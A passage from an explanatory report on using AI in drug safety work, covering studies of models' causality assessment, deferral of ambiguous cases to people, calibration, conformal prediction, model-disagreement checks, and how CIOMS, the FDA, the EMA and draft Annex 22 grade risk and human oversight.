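| Probable | 87 | 79% | 80% |
| Possible | 39 | 28% | 31% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% | 89% |

Of the pairs that experts called "possible", Gemini labelled 41% "unlikely" and 32% "probable". Ha and colleagues suggest using models for a first sorting and having experts carefully review the cases that a model labels "possible". But with these results, experts would review little more than a quarter of the pairs they would call "possible", because Gemini would have given the others a more definite label.

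Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, got poorer results from small models trained on biomedical text. On 150 reports, their best combination of model, prompt and assessment method gave the same final category as two experts 64% of the time. The models did badly on central questions such as whether the timing was plausible and whether something else could have caused the event, and they often gave irrelevant answers.

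The two experts in that study agreed with each other on every question in all 150 reports, which is surprising because experienced raters often disagree about causality. Judging the 64% requires knowing how well another qualified person would have matched the two experts, and because of their complete agreement, the study gives little idea of that.

Judging whether a drug caused an event is harder to automate than data entry, partly because experts disagree. The "possible" category is meant for cases with incomplete information or competing explanations, and experts often differ over what belongs there. Some of the low score for "possible" may therefore reflect problems with the answer key rather than the model's mistakes, although nobody knows how much.

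The other reason is that reports often lack the facts needed to decide. If the problem comes back when the patient takes the drug again, that is strong evidence against the drug, but Ha and colleagues found a record of this in only 0.4% of the FDA's roughly 1.48 million cases from 2024. Dates can also be missing or misleading. In the five reports that the experts had to set aside in the suspect-drug study, every drug appeared to have been started after the event it supposedly caused, apparently because someone had entered the first of the month when the exact day was unknown.

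Both research teams selected reports with full dates for every drug and gave the models structured fields instead of a doctor's letter. Ordinary reports will often be messier, and AI and people could each do worse on them, so a company would have to test both. But the samples also contained an unusually large share of patients taking many drugs, whose cases are hard to untangle.

### Signal detection

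Comparing AI with people makes little sense for the first step of signal detection, a statistical search across millions of reports that nobody could do by hand. A comparison becomes useful afterwards, when specialists decide which of the resulting signals deserve attention.

Part of this later work is looking for other explanations. If a migraine drug seems to be linked to a rash, specialists check whether the patients were also taking another drug known to cause rashes. In use case F of the CIOMS report, researchers tried to speed up this search for galcanezumab, a migraine drug, in the FDA's database. The method picked out other drugs that appeared unusually often alongside the event. If the label of one of these listed the event, the researchers removed the reports that included that drug and repeated the statistical analysis.

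Between 13% and 20% of the signals disappeared, depending on which drug galcanezumab was compared with. For the remaining signals, specialists would have an estimated 15% to 26% fewer reports to review by hand. CIOMS gives no score for specialists who worked through the same signals without the method. A shorter list is an improvement only if the discarded signals were false, and a patient who took another drug that can cause rashes may still have got the rash from galcanezumab.

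### How long a result lasts

Several of these results are already out of date. Use case A relied on GPT-4, and use case E did not use a language model at all. Heckmann and colleagues chose the top biomedical models on a public leaderboard in January 2025, but their paper came out in May 2026. Their largest models could take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly three thousand words. General judgements also go out of date. Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* reports FDA officials' view that AI could not yet fully replace human experts in important drug safety work, but they were judging the systems of the time.

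A test result applies to a particular model version, prompt and kind of input. Once a company replaces the model, it can no longer use an old finding that AI was "below human level" to decide whether the performance condition applies, but it also cannot assume that the new model is good enough. In the test by Ha and colleagues, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 agreed with the experts in 68.6% of assessments, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google DeepMind last updated in June 2025, agreed in 80.4%.

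A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because the model may do better when given more information. In use case D of the CIOMS report, GPT-4 translated plain-English questions into queries for a drug safety database. It succeeded in 8.3% of attempts when it had only a description of the database's structure, and in 78.3% when the researchers added a document explaining the business context.

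Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, argues that companies must re-establish trust in a system with every new model version, update and year of use. He works for ArisGlobal, a supplier of drug safety software, so this burden falls partly on his own employer's products. The company in use case A similarly kept its model locked and planned to test new versions on a broad set of cases before releasing them.

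Retesting needn't be expensive, because a company can reuse its staff's results. Once it has measured its staff on a set of cases with independent answers, it can run each new model on the same cases. It has to measure the staff again only if their work or the incoming reports change. However, it should keep the cases private. Ha and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the public FDA reports during training, though they doubt that memorisation alone explains the results, since the FDA's database contains no causality verdicts. They have now published their cases, so models trained later may have seen the test itself.

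Better models won't remove every obstacle in causality assessment. They can't recover a start date that nobody wrote down, and if experts still disagree about a case, there is no settled answer to match. A company whose software performs as well as its staff on average may therefore still have to give ambiguous reports like these to a person.

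## How are complex or ambiguous cases found and passed to a person?

An organisation has to find ambiguous reports as they arrive, and the AI's own labels may not help much. In the test by Ha and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed most of the pairs that experts called "possible".

Complex reports are easier to find than ambiguous ones, because software can count the drugs, events and empty fields in a report. A company might send every report with more than ten suspect drugs to a specialist. But that rule could send reports whose answer is obvious and miss a report with one drug whose meaning depends on an abbreviation nobody can decipher.

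### Four sources of ambiguity

Sometimes a report lacks the fact that would settle the question. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes patients' names from narratives but leaves in the letters "AF". If these are the patient's initials, the software has exposed personal data. If they stand for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, deleting them would remove part of the medical history. Even a specialist may be unable to tell which is meant from the surrounding text. A person can help mainly by checking other information, such as the patient's other medicines, or by asking the doctor who wrote the text. On the WHO's causality scale, as set out in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, assessors can call a case "conditional" while they wait for more data, or "unassessable" if the information is too poor and nobody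 can add to it.

In other reports, more than one answer is acceptable. A coder could reasonably file "passed out" under either syncope or loss of consciousness, which are separate terms in MedDRA. CIOMS warns that testers may be wrong to count a neighbouring term as an error. If the software splits its probability between the two terms, its output will look uncertain, but a person has little to resolve. The company can write down which term it prefers and have the software apply it.

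Experts may also disagree when they have the same information. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers read 50 case reports and judged whether better care could have avoided each drug reaction. Their overall kappa was 0.31. One pair agreed on 90% of the reports and another on only 52%. If a company passes a case like this to one person, the result depends on who is on duty, so a second opinion or a small panel would be more useful.

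A report can also be clear to a person but unlike anything in the system's training data. Software trained on reports about tablets might receive its first report about a gene therapy, which an experienced assessor could handle easily. The system that overlooked serious events with over-the-counter medicines failed for a similar reason. There is a strong case for having a person assess such reports, but somebody or something first has to notice that they are unusual. The software's own confidence scores may not show this, because they can be high even on unfamiliar input.

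### When deferral pays

Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person instead of answering it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957. Chow's reject rule assumes that the system gives each possible answer a probability. If the most likely answer has probability p, the system's chance of error is 1 − p, and it should pass the case on when:

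(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of passing the case on

This works if passing a case on has a fixed cost and always leads to the right answer. People make mistakes too, so the right-hand side should include the cost of theirs:

AI's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + person's chance of error × cost of an error

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives a threshold:

AI's chance of error > person's chance of error + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

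Suppose that missing a serious event counts as a loss of 1,000 units, that a review counts as a loss of 5, and that the person gets 2% of such cases wrong. The case should then go to the person if the AI's chance of error is above 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%. If the AI has a 4% chance of missing the event, the average loss is 40 units without a review and 5 + 20 = 25 with one, so it is better to pass the case on. If the AI's chance of error is only 1%, the average loss without a review is 10 units, and a review would raise it by 15.

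Now suppose that the reports are so ambiguous that the person errs on 30% of them. The threshold rises to 30.5%. Even if the AI gets a quarter of these reports wrong, leaving a report to it costs 250 units on average, while passing it on costs 305. Whatever makes a report hard for software often makes it hard for people too, so a person won't necessarily do better on an ambiguous report. The company needs to know how often its staff are wrong on the ambiguous reports in particular, which it can't learn from their overall error rate.

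A person may still be worth the cost if they can get information that the software lacks. Phoning the hospital might raise the cost of review from 5 units to 50 but cut the person's errors from 30% to 5%. The threshold would then be 10%, so the company should pass to a person the reports that the AI gets wrong a quarter of the time. The CIOMS rule requires a company to consider a manual step for an ambiguous case, and the company could reasonably decide that this step should be a phone call.

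### Setting a confidence threshold

Most systems don't come with a known chance of error for each case. They produce a confidence score, and the company chooses a threshold below which a person gets the case. Draft Annex 22 raises the same idea for medicines manufacturing, in the form of an "undecided" flag. A higher threshold makes the AI's remaining answers more reliable but leaves more work for people. Two measures describe the trade-off:

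coverage = cases the AI answers ÷ all cases

selective error rate = cases the AI answers wrongly ÷ cases the AI answers

Suppose an AI is very confident about 800 of 1,000 reports and gets 1% of those 800 wrong. It is less confident about another 150 and gets 10% of them wrong, and it is least confident about the last 50 and gets 40% of them wrong. Suppose people would get 2% of the 150 wrong and 30% of the 50.

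| Reports passed to a person | Coverage | AI's errors | Selective error rate | Errors by AI and people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43 | 4.3% | 43 |
| The 50 hardest | 95% | 23 | 2.4% | 38 |
| The 200 hardest | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 26 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, but the company would still have errors in 2.6% of its reports, because people make mistakes on the hard ones. With the costs from the worked example, passing 200 reports to a person is the right choice. The AI's error rate is 10% on the middle group, where the threshold for review is 2.5%, and 40% on the hardest group, where the threshold is 30.5%. Its 1% error rate on the rest is too low to justify a review.

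This reasoning depends on calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. Testers often sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of cases in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose that software assigns 99% confidence to each of 1,000 reports but gets 40 of them wrong. This gap of only three percentage points matters because the estimated 1% chance of error is below the 2.5% threshold and the real 4% is above it, so the software keeps 1,000 reports that should have gone to a person. The company can correct this by using old cases with known answers to measure how often the software is right when its score is 99%. It has to repeat the measurement when the model or the incoming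 reports change. It should also check each language and product group separately, because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another can cancel out.

### Sets of plausible answers

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one answer with a score, the system returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The company starts with a number of cases, n, whose correct answers it knows and which the developers did not use for training. For each case, it calculates how badly the system did:

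score = 1 − probability that the system gave to the correct answer

It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 950th. If the 950th score is 0.92, the set for a new report includes every code the system gives a probability of at least 8%. If the set contains only one code, that code can go straight into the database. If it contains both "syncope" and "heart attack", a person should decide, and they can see from the set which codes are in doubt.

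The method works even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the old cases show how far to trust them. However, the 95% is an average over all reports, so the sets could contain the right answer for 97% of English reports and only 70% of Japanese ones and still meet the target. Single-code sets may also be wrong more than 5% of the time, and nobody will check those reports. The guarantee also requires new reports to resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover the first gene therapy report. For causality assessment, where experts disagree about the correct answer, it is unclear what the set should contain.

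### Systems trained to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how well the person would do. Developers can include this by training the system on cases for which they have both the correct answer and a person's answer. Mou and colleagues set out the standard version. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. Training aims to minimise the average of:

(1 − r) × [AI is wrong] + r × [person is wrong]

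Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The best policy is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the AI to be right about the case. This is the earlier cost rule with the cost of review set to zero, so a company that pays its reviewers needs to add that cost.

Computers can't easily optimise a formula made of ones and zeros, so developers use a smooth substitute. They give the model one extra output, "pass on", alongside the normal answers, and train it to reduce:

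−log(probability of the correct answer) − [person was right] × log(probability of "pass on")

The first part trains the model to do the task. The second raises the score for "pass on" in the kinds of cases that the person got right, and the system passes a case to the person when that score is the highest. A drug safety company that has measured its staff against independent answers already has the right sort of data, though perhaps not enough.

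The trained system can become outdated when people's performance changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their system therefore tracks whether the expert's latest answers were right, and passes on fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. It beat ordinary deferral on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated. Someone also has to verify the expert's decisions soon afterwards, and in drug safety the truth about a suspected reaction may take years to emerge or never become known.

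### What experiments on deferral have found

The best-known experiments are in medical imaging. In 2023, Google researchers and their partners published CoDoC, which uses past cases to learn the AI confidence scores at which clinicians did better than the AI. In a recalculation from existing UK mammogram records, it gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Researchers have since run trials of risk-based reading in actual screening programmes.

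Later results for classic deferral are less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. For 14 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

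Sun and colleagues then added a third option, passing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's answer. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist. The system did equally well when it was told only which finding was in question and given no information about the image. In effect, it had learned a fixed rule about which findings to pass on.

The size of this gain is hard to explain. A system that knows only the finding must send all images to the same reader for that finding, so the readers' accuracy would have to differ greatly from one finding to another. Yet choosing between the AI and unaided radiologists brought no benefit, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the system learned accidental patterns from the small dataset. They also had to merge the radiologists' readings into those of a single imaginary expert. On two larger datasets, classic deferral beat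 the best single reader, 95.0% against 91.0% on one and 95.3% against 94.0% on the other, but there the AI's answers were simulated by changing correct answers at random.

A system can pass on only part of a case. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes software that outlines organs or diseased tissue on scans and passes only selected pixels to an expert. This method improved the outlines mainly in small, faint or ambiguous areas. A drug safety system could fill in a report's clear fields and pass only an ambiguous abbreviation such as "AF" to a person, which would take far less work than having someone redo the report.

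AI help is not always useful to the person who receives a case. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites an analysis by Dai and Singh of how to use AI in patient care. For patients at intermediate risk, whose cases were the most uncertain, using no AI was sometimes best. Afroogh and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their own framework that people should never work entirely without AI, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

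### Confident errors

All these methods have trouble when an AI is confident but wrong, because nothing in its answer triggers a referral to a person. Adjusting the threshold slightly won't help if the wrong answers have the same scores as the right ones.

In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on drug-induced liver injury. In June 2026, they asked five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, how likely each of 47 drugs was to harm the liver. Each model answered three times from memory and three times from a packet of article titles and abstracts. It had to give a risk score and a confidence score, both from 0 to 100, and it could decline to judge.

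For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence about liver injury. When the models answered from memory, the rate at which they declined to judge these drugs ranged from 5.3% (Qwen3.6-35B) to 33.3% (GPT-5.5). An answer from memory can be correct, because some of the drugs are old and well known. But the models also answered more than half the time on 25 drugs chosen for being recent or little known.

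Every model gave some low-risk answers with a confidence of at least 70 for drugs that reference databases list as harmful to the liver. Not all of these answers were clinical mistakes. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk answers the models gave from memory, and one found every risk category reasonable. The other objected to three answers. Two concerned bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic with rare reports of liver injury, and the expert thought the model should have declined to judge. In the third, the model put aliskiren, a blood pressure drug, in a defensible category but gave it a risk score of zero with high confidence, which might well lead a drug safety assessor to stop investigating.

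Asking a model the same question several times can expose some errors. One version of this, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −sum over all meanings of (share of answers with that meaning × log of that share)

If a model gives ten answers that all mean the same thing, their entropy is zero. If five give the drug as the cause and five give an infection, the entropy is much higher, and the case can go to a person. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a critical review, notes that this method detects some invented answers but misses some systematic errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. For example, an AI that has learned to associate over-the-counter medicines with harmless events could make the same mistake in all ten answers, and the entropy would be zero.

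### Fixed rules

Because an AI can be confident and wrong, a company can send whole types of case to people regardless of the AI's confidence. These might include all deaths, all pregnancies, products in their first year on the market, and reports without a start date. Software can apply such a rule reliably because it only has to recognise the type of case. CIOMS mentions a related measure, a refusal policy that specifies which tasks a system will accept.

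Shi and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. They prompted the models to decline or to answer that the risk was uncertain if the packet held no direct evidence. All five models then declined for all 38 drugs, and only one confident low-risk answer remained for a drug listed as harmful. When there was direct evidence, no model declined, although Qwen3.6-35B gave a definite risk level in only 25.9% of its answers.

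A separate process had sorted the articles, and the prompt stated how many contained direct evidence, so the models did not have to detect that evidence was missing. The result shows that current models follow a clear instruction to decline, which is useful but much more limited than detecting their own errors. A smaller follow-up with two of the models used a stronger warning about uncertainty and no articles. The two models declined more often but still gave some low-risk answers for drugs listed as harmful.

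A rule also depends on the information it uses. When Shi and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts again, they found direct evidence for five more drugs, which the models had declined to judge. The original packets had therefore covered only 9 of the 14 drugs with such evidence. In a company, this kind of mistake would send some reports to a person unnecessarily. If a review counts as 5 units and a missed serious event as 1,000, the company could accept many unnecessary reviews.

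In a 2025 Scientific Reports article, Hakim and colleagues combined fixed rules with measures of uncertainty to check a language model that turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. The article was among the first to propose such guardrails for language models in drug safety. One check screened for incoming documents unlike the model's training data, and another marked words in the output about which the model was uncertain. A third compared the drug names and adverse events in the translation with those in the original. If a drug appeared only in the translation, the system flagged the error however confident the model was. The comparison can still miss some confident errors, such as a translation that names the right two drugs but attributes a rash to the wrong one.

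The main weakness of fixed rules is that somebody has to know in advance where the system fails. Until the developers discovered the problem with over-the-counter medicines, they would have had no reason to write a rule sending all reports about them to people. To find such problems, a company has to check some of the answers its software gives with high confidence, because the cases the software passes to people can't reveal them.

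### Disagreement between models

Another option is to run a second model and send a case to a person when the two disagree. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel with the main system, either once or continuously. This can catch errors that the main system makes with high confidence and that no one thought to write a rule for, as long as the second model does not make them too.

Suppose that two models each get 5% of yes-or-no questions about seriousness wrong, and that their errors are independent. They will both be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and disagree in 9.5%. If people review only the cases where the models disagree, the company can reduce unseen errors from 5% of cases to 0.25%. If the models share half their errors, they are both wrong in 2.5% of cases and disagree in only 5%. Ten times as many errors then get past the reviewers, even though having fewer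 cases to review looks like an improvement.

Real models probably share many of their errors. Companies often train them on similar text, and two systems that learned coding from the same old case reports may have learned the same mistakes. The five models in the liver study came from different developers, yet all gave confident low-risk answers for drugs listed as harmful. A company can measure the overlap by running both models on cases with independent answers and counting how often both are wrong. If the overlap is large, a simple program that searches for words such as "hospital" or "died" may be a better second check than another language model, even if it is much less accurate, because it fails for different reasons.

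## When is the risk too high, even if the system performs well?

Suppose a company's software sorts reports more accurately than the staff and passes doubtful cases to a specialist. Under the CIOMS rule, the company must still consider a manual step if the risks are "unacceptably high". The EU's AI Act uses the similar phrase "unacceptable risk" in an unrelated sense, to refer to banned uses of AI. CIOMS describes risk by the likelihood of a bad outcome and the harm it would do, but doesn't say what level is unacceptable. A company therefore needs a way to grade risks and a reason for treating a particular grade as too high.

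### How regulators grade risk

The US method comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers the processing of adverse event reports. A company first states the question the AI will help to answer and the AI's role. It then rates model influence (how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be). The two ratings form a matrix in which risk is lowest when both are low and rises with either.

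In one of the agency's examples, a company wants AI to decide which participants in a trial can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because both model influence and decision consequence are high: the AI alone decides, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. In the other example, AI checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of an injectable medicine. The consequence is again high because a wrong volume could cause medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the AI's influence low and the overall risk medium.

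In the vial example, an extra check lowers the AI's influence but not the consequence rating, because the FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model. In this matrix, a company can use such a check to bring a high-consequence task down to medium risk, but apparently not to low.

The FDA grades the risk of a use without considering the model's accuracy, so a company can't lower the grade by buying a better model. Riskier uses then have to meet stricter performance criteria and require more documentation. Under the CIOMS definition, a better model can lower the risk, because the likelihood of a bad outcome depends partly on how often the software is wrong. The rule's risk condition therefore depends more on performance than its wording suggests.

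The FDA had not finalised the guidance by the summer of 2026. The agency's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still calls it a draft, as does an August alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The alert describes a newer FDA paper, which proposes a similar matrix for medical devices that use generative AI. One axis runs from software that gives information to software that acts on its own, and the other shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny to expect in each part of the matrix.

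The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) 2024 reflection paper on AI classes a use as "high patient risk" if it affects patient safety and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects a regulator's decisions. Almost any drug safety task could affect patients, so the "high patient risk" category may not help much to separate urgent tasks from routine ones. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the two agencies issued joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, which include a risk-based approach.

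CIOMS says a company should consider more factors, including how likely a failure is, how easily someone would notice it, what type of AI is involved and where in the process it sits. It counts new substances, clinical trials and public health emergencies as high-risk settings. It also warns that a failure may spread when several AI agents depend on one another. The FDA mentions detectability only in a footnote, as a factor that some risk tools include.

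The CIOMS approach can lead to circular reasoning. A company may take existing human oversight into account when it grades the risk, and it also uses the grade to decide how much oversight it needs. It could grade the risk as low because a person checks the output, and then remove that person because the risk is low. The company can avoid this by grading the task twice, once as if nobody checked the output and once with the planned human check.

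### A missed duplicate and a late signal

CIOMS contrasts a missed duplicate in a very large database with the late detection of a serious signal when huge numbers of people are taking the medicine. Applied to a newly launched medicine, the factors might look like this:

| | Missed duplicate | Late signal |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the AI | High if nobody else looks for duplicates | High if people see only what the software selects |
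| Consequence | Usually small, as one case counts twice | Possibly severe, as doctors go on prescribing without a warning |
| Likelihood | High, since no detector finds every duplicate | Low |
| Detectability | Fair, because specialists may notice when they read the cases | Poor, because nobody investigates a signal that never appeared |
| Likely grade | Low to medium | High |

The harm from a late signal depends on how many people take the medicine. Suppose 100,000 people start taking it each month and it causes liver failure in 1 in 5,000 of them. That is 20 patients a month, so a six-month delay would affect 120. If only 1,000 people started taking it each month, the same delay would affect about one, even if the software and its accuracy were the same.

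A company should grade each kind of error separately, because one system can make errors with very different consequences. Duplicate detection is low-risk if the software's only possible mistake is to leave a duplicate in the database. If the software also deletes reports, it could remove real cases and hide a signal. The earlier VigiBase detector could have done this in the two African countries where it performed badly. A company could reasonably let such software mark suspected duplicates on its own but require a person to decide on deletions.

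### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports describe a new reaction. If people miss 2% of all reports at random, they still catch about 98 of the 100, and analysts can find the signal. A system that misses exactly those 100 reports has an error rate of 1%, half the human rate, but it loses the whole signal.

The example is extreme, but the system that overlooked serious events with over-the-counter medicines failed in a similar way. Software applies what it has learned to every report, so if it misclassifies one description of a new reaction, it will probably misclassify the next one too. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, ρ. It is 0 if missing one report has no bearing on the others, and 1 if the software either finds every report in a group or misses them all. If the chance of missing each of n reports is p, the average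 number missed is n × p whatever the correlation. The spread around that average does depend on it:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Suppose there are 100 reports of each new reaction. If people miss 2% of reports, each independently of the others, they miss 2 reports per reaction on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.4. The chance that they miss ten or more is about 3 in 100,000. Suppose also that for every 100 new reactions, the software finds all the reports on 99 and none on the other one. It misses only 1 report per reaction on average, but the standard deviation is about 10. A company that compared only the averages would choose the software, even though it completely misses one in every 100 new reactions.

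Human errors can also cluster. Staff who learned from the same manual may all give a new reaction the same wrong code, and a correlation of 0.05 between errors would raise the standard deviation of the number of errors from 1.4 to 3.4. A company should measure how errors cluster among its staff as well as in its software. It can sort the test results by medicine and type of reaction, and look for groups in which nearly every report contains an error.

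There is still reason to expect errors to cluster more in software, because one program handles all the reports, while staff differ in training and experience. If several companies bought the same program, they could all miss the same signal. A regulator's database might then reveal it only through reports that doctors and patients sent to the regulator directly.

### What a test cannot rule out

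Sorting test results by reaction helps only with reactions that somebody already knows about. A company can also test its software on past signals, but there are too few of them to say much about rare failures. Suppose that the software finds all 300 signals in a test. The highest miss rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p of about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of signals tested. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 signal in 10,000, the company would need to test it on about 30,000 past signals without a failure, and no company is likely to have that many. The calculation also assumes that future signals will resemble past ones, which is least certain for a new type of medicine.

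The best reason for a risk condition that does not depend on measured performance is that a system can score well on tests while its rarest and most harmful failures remain almost unmeasured. If a company knew exactly how often its software would fail, and with what consequences, it could calculate the risk from those figures and would hardly need a separate condition.

Nobody has tested drug safety staff on 30,000 signals either. The argument for keeping a person in control therefore assumes that an experienced assessor is more likely than the software to notice something unfamiliar. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a slide from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, gives this some support by listing unforeseen situations among the things AI handles badly. It also warns that people who are out of the loop lose awareness of the situation and then take over less well. An assessor who is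 supposed to catch the unfamiliar case probably has to read reports regularly, because the software may not raise an alarm.

Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person in control. When a patient suffers harm, it seems right that somebody can explain the decision and answer for it. But the FDA holds companies responsible for safety monitoring and reporting regardless of the technology they use, so they remain responsible when they automate a task. A senior physician could answer for the decision to use the software, and for the checks on it, without deciding every case. Accountability is a good reason to name that physician, but it doesn't justify a manual step that makes the results worse. A reviewer with no time to read the reports couldn't properly answer for them.

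### The harm a less accurate person can do

The main objection to a separate risk condition is that it could harm patients. Suppose people miss 5% of serious reports and the software misses 3%. Out of 100,000 serious reports, people would miss 5,000 and the software 3,000. If the company leaves the decision to people because the stakes are high, it accepts 2,000 additional missed reports.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the software is to hide a signal that people would have found. Leaving the decision to people reduces the expected harm only if:

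chance of a hidden signal × harm from a hidden signal > additional missed reports × harm per missed report

Suppose the company counts each missed report as 1 unit of harm and a hidden signal as 100,000. The 2,000 additional misses then carry the same expected harm as a 2% chance per year that the software hides a signal. If the company's medicines produce about five new signals a year, the perfect score on 300 past signals is compatible with any yearly chance of hiding one from zero to about 5%. The test can't show whether the chance is above or below 2%, so someone has to make a judgement.

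That judgement will often favour the software for an old medicine with well-known side effects, because a hidden signal is less likely and the additional missed reports are certain to accumulate. CIOMS also stresses that both people and AI make mistakes, so a company can't justify a manual step just because the software is imperfect.

The objection is less convincing if the company can keep the software's accuracy and also have people read some reports independently. If the software sorts all 10,000 reports in the example and people read a random 5% without seeing its answers, those 500 reports would include about five of the 100 on the new reaction. The chance of including none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A small sample is quite likely to reveal a large cluster of errors if the readers recognise the reaction and somebody sees that the errors are related.

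Checking a 5% sample may be too slow for a new medicine. If a serious signal should be visible after ten reports, the sample has only a 40% chance of including even one of them. People would have to read most or all of the early reports, which is feasible while there are few. The case for this manual step is strong even if the software performs better on average, because the company can limit the step to one medicine and a few months. During that time, people can also start from the software's answers, though this may or may not make them more accurate.

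Sampling does not help when a single error can do irreversible harm. In the FDA's trial example, a participant wrongly sent home could die before anyone reviewed the decision. If the AI predicts reactions to the drug better than doctors do, leaving the decision to a doctor might lead to more deaths. But the company could instead keep every participant in hospital for 24 hours, as before. Similarly, in drug safety, a company could treat all reports about a new medicine as serious until it knows more, and accept the additional work. A company with the resources to treat every case with the same caution does not have to choose between a less accurate person and a more accurate machine.

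### Who sets the limit?

CIOMS, the FDA's draft and the EMA's two categories don't give a number above which a risk becomes unacceptable. Canada's government uses a questionnaire to give automated decisions a percentage score and one of four impact levels, but the percentage is not a probability of harm. The FDA's matrix ranks uses of AI but doesn't mark a point at which a person must take over. Even for high-risk uses, the draft calls for stronger evidence and stricter performance criteria.

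In practice, the company usually sets the limit. The FDA describes the grading as a matter of judgement for both the company and the agency, and strongly encourages companies to discuss it early. But it allows companies doing drug safety work to go through all the steps of the framework without consulting it first. These companies generally keep their procedures on file and show them to the agency on request, for example during an inspection, so an inspector may see their reasoning only after the software has been running for some time.

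This leaves the decision with the organisation that saves money by automating. CIOMS recommends that companies document the risk assessment, the acceptance criteria and the plan for human oversight, which at least gives an inspector something to examine. It also advises reviewing the risk assessment regularly and whenever performance problems appear.

A company can make its limit easier to examine by stating it as a number of patients. With the medicine that causes 20 cases of liver failure a month, a check that would reveal a hidden signal within one month limits the number of patients harmed before discovery to about 20. A quarterly check would allow about 60. If the company considers 60 unacceptable, it needs either the monthly check or people who read the reports as they arrive. An inspector can question the company's limit and ask whether the check would find the signal in time.

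## Which laws and official rules reserve the final output for a person?

The CIOMS rule is guidance, and European regulators are still working on their own guidance for AI in drug safety. EMA (2026) told industry representatives in June 2026 that this guidance would be written as questions and answers, with a draft for public comment in spring 2027. EU law already requires every company that sells a medicine to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, but this person answers for the safety system as a whole and doesn't have to decide each case.

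The closest official text is a draft EU annex on medicines manufacturing, which requires AI to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Laws in other fields also reserve decisions for people, mostly depending on how the decision affects someone. Under those laws, a company would still need a person even if its software made fewer mistakes.

### Draft Annex 22

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of standards that companies follow so that every batch of a medicine has the right quality. The EU publishes detailed GMP guidelines with annexes on special topics. The EMA's inspectors wrote the proposed annex on AI, *Annex 22*, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates in many countries align their standards. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the annex also matters outside Europe,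 because manufacturers anywhere must meet EU standards to export to the EU.

The draft covers "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be software that examines photographs of filled vials and rejects cracked ones.

Under clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If inspectors find 96% of cracked vials, the company can't set the software's target at 95%. The company also has to know how well its inspectors perform, and Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. He gives no data for this, but the clause would force many companies to start measuring.

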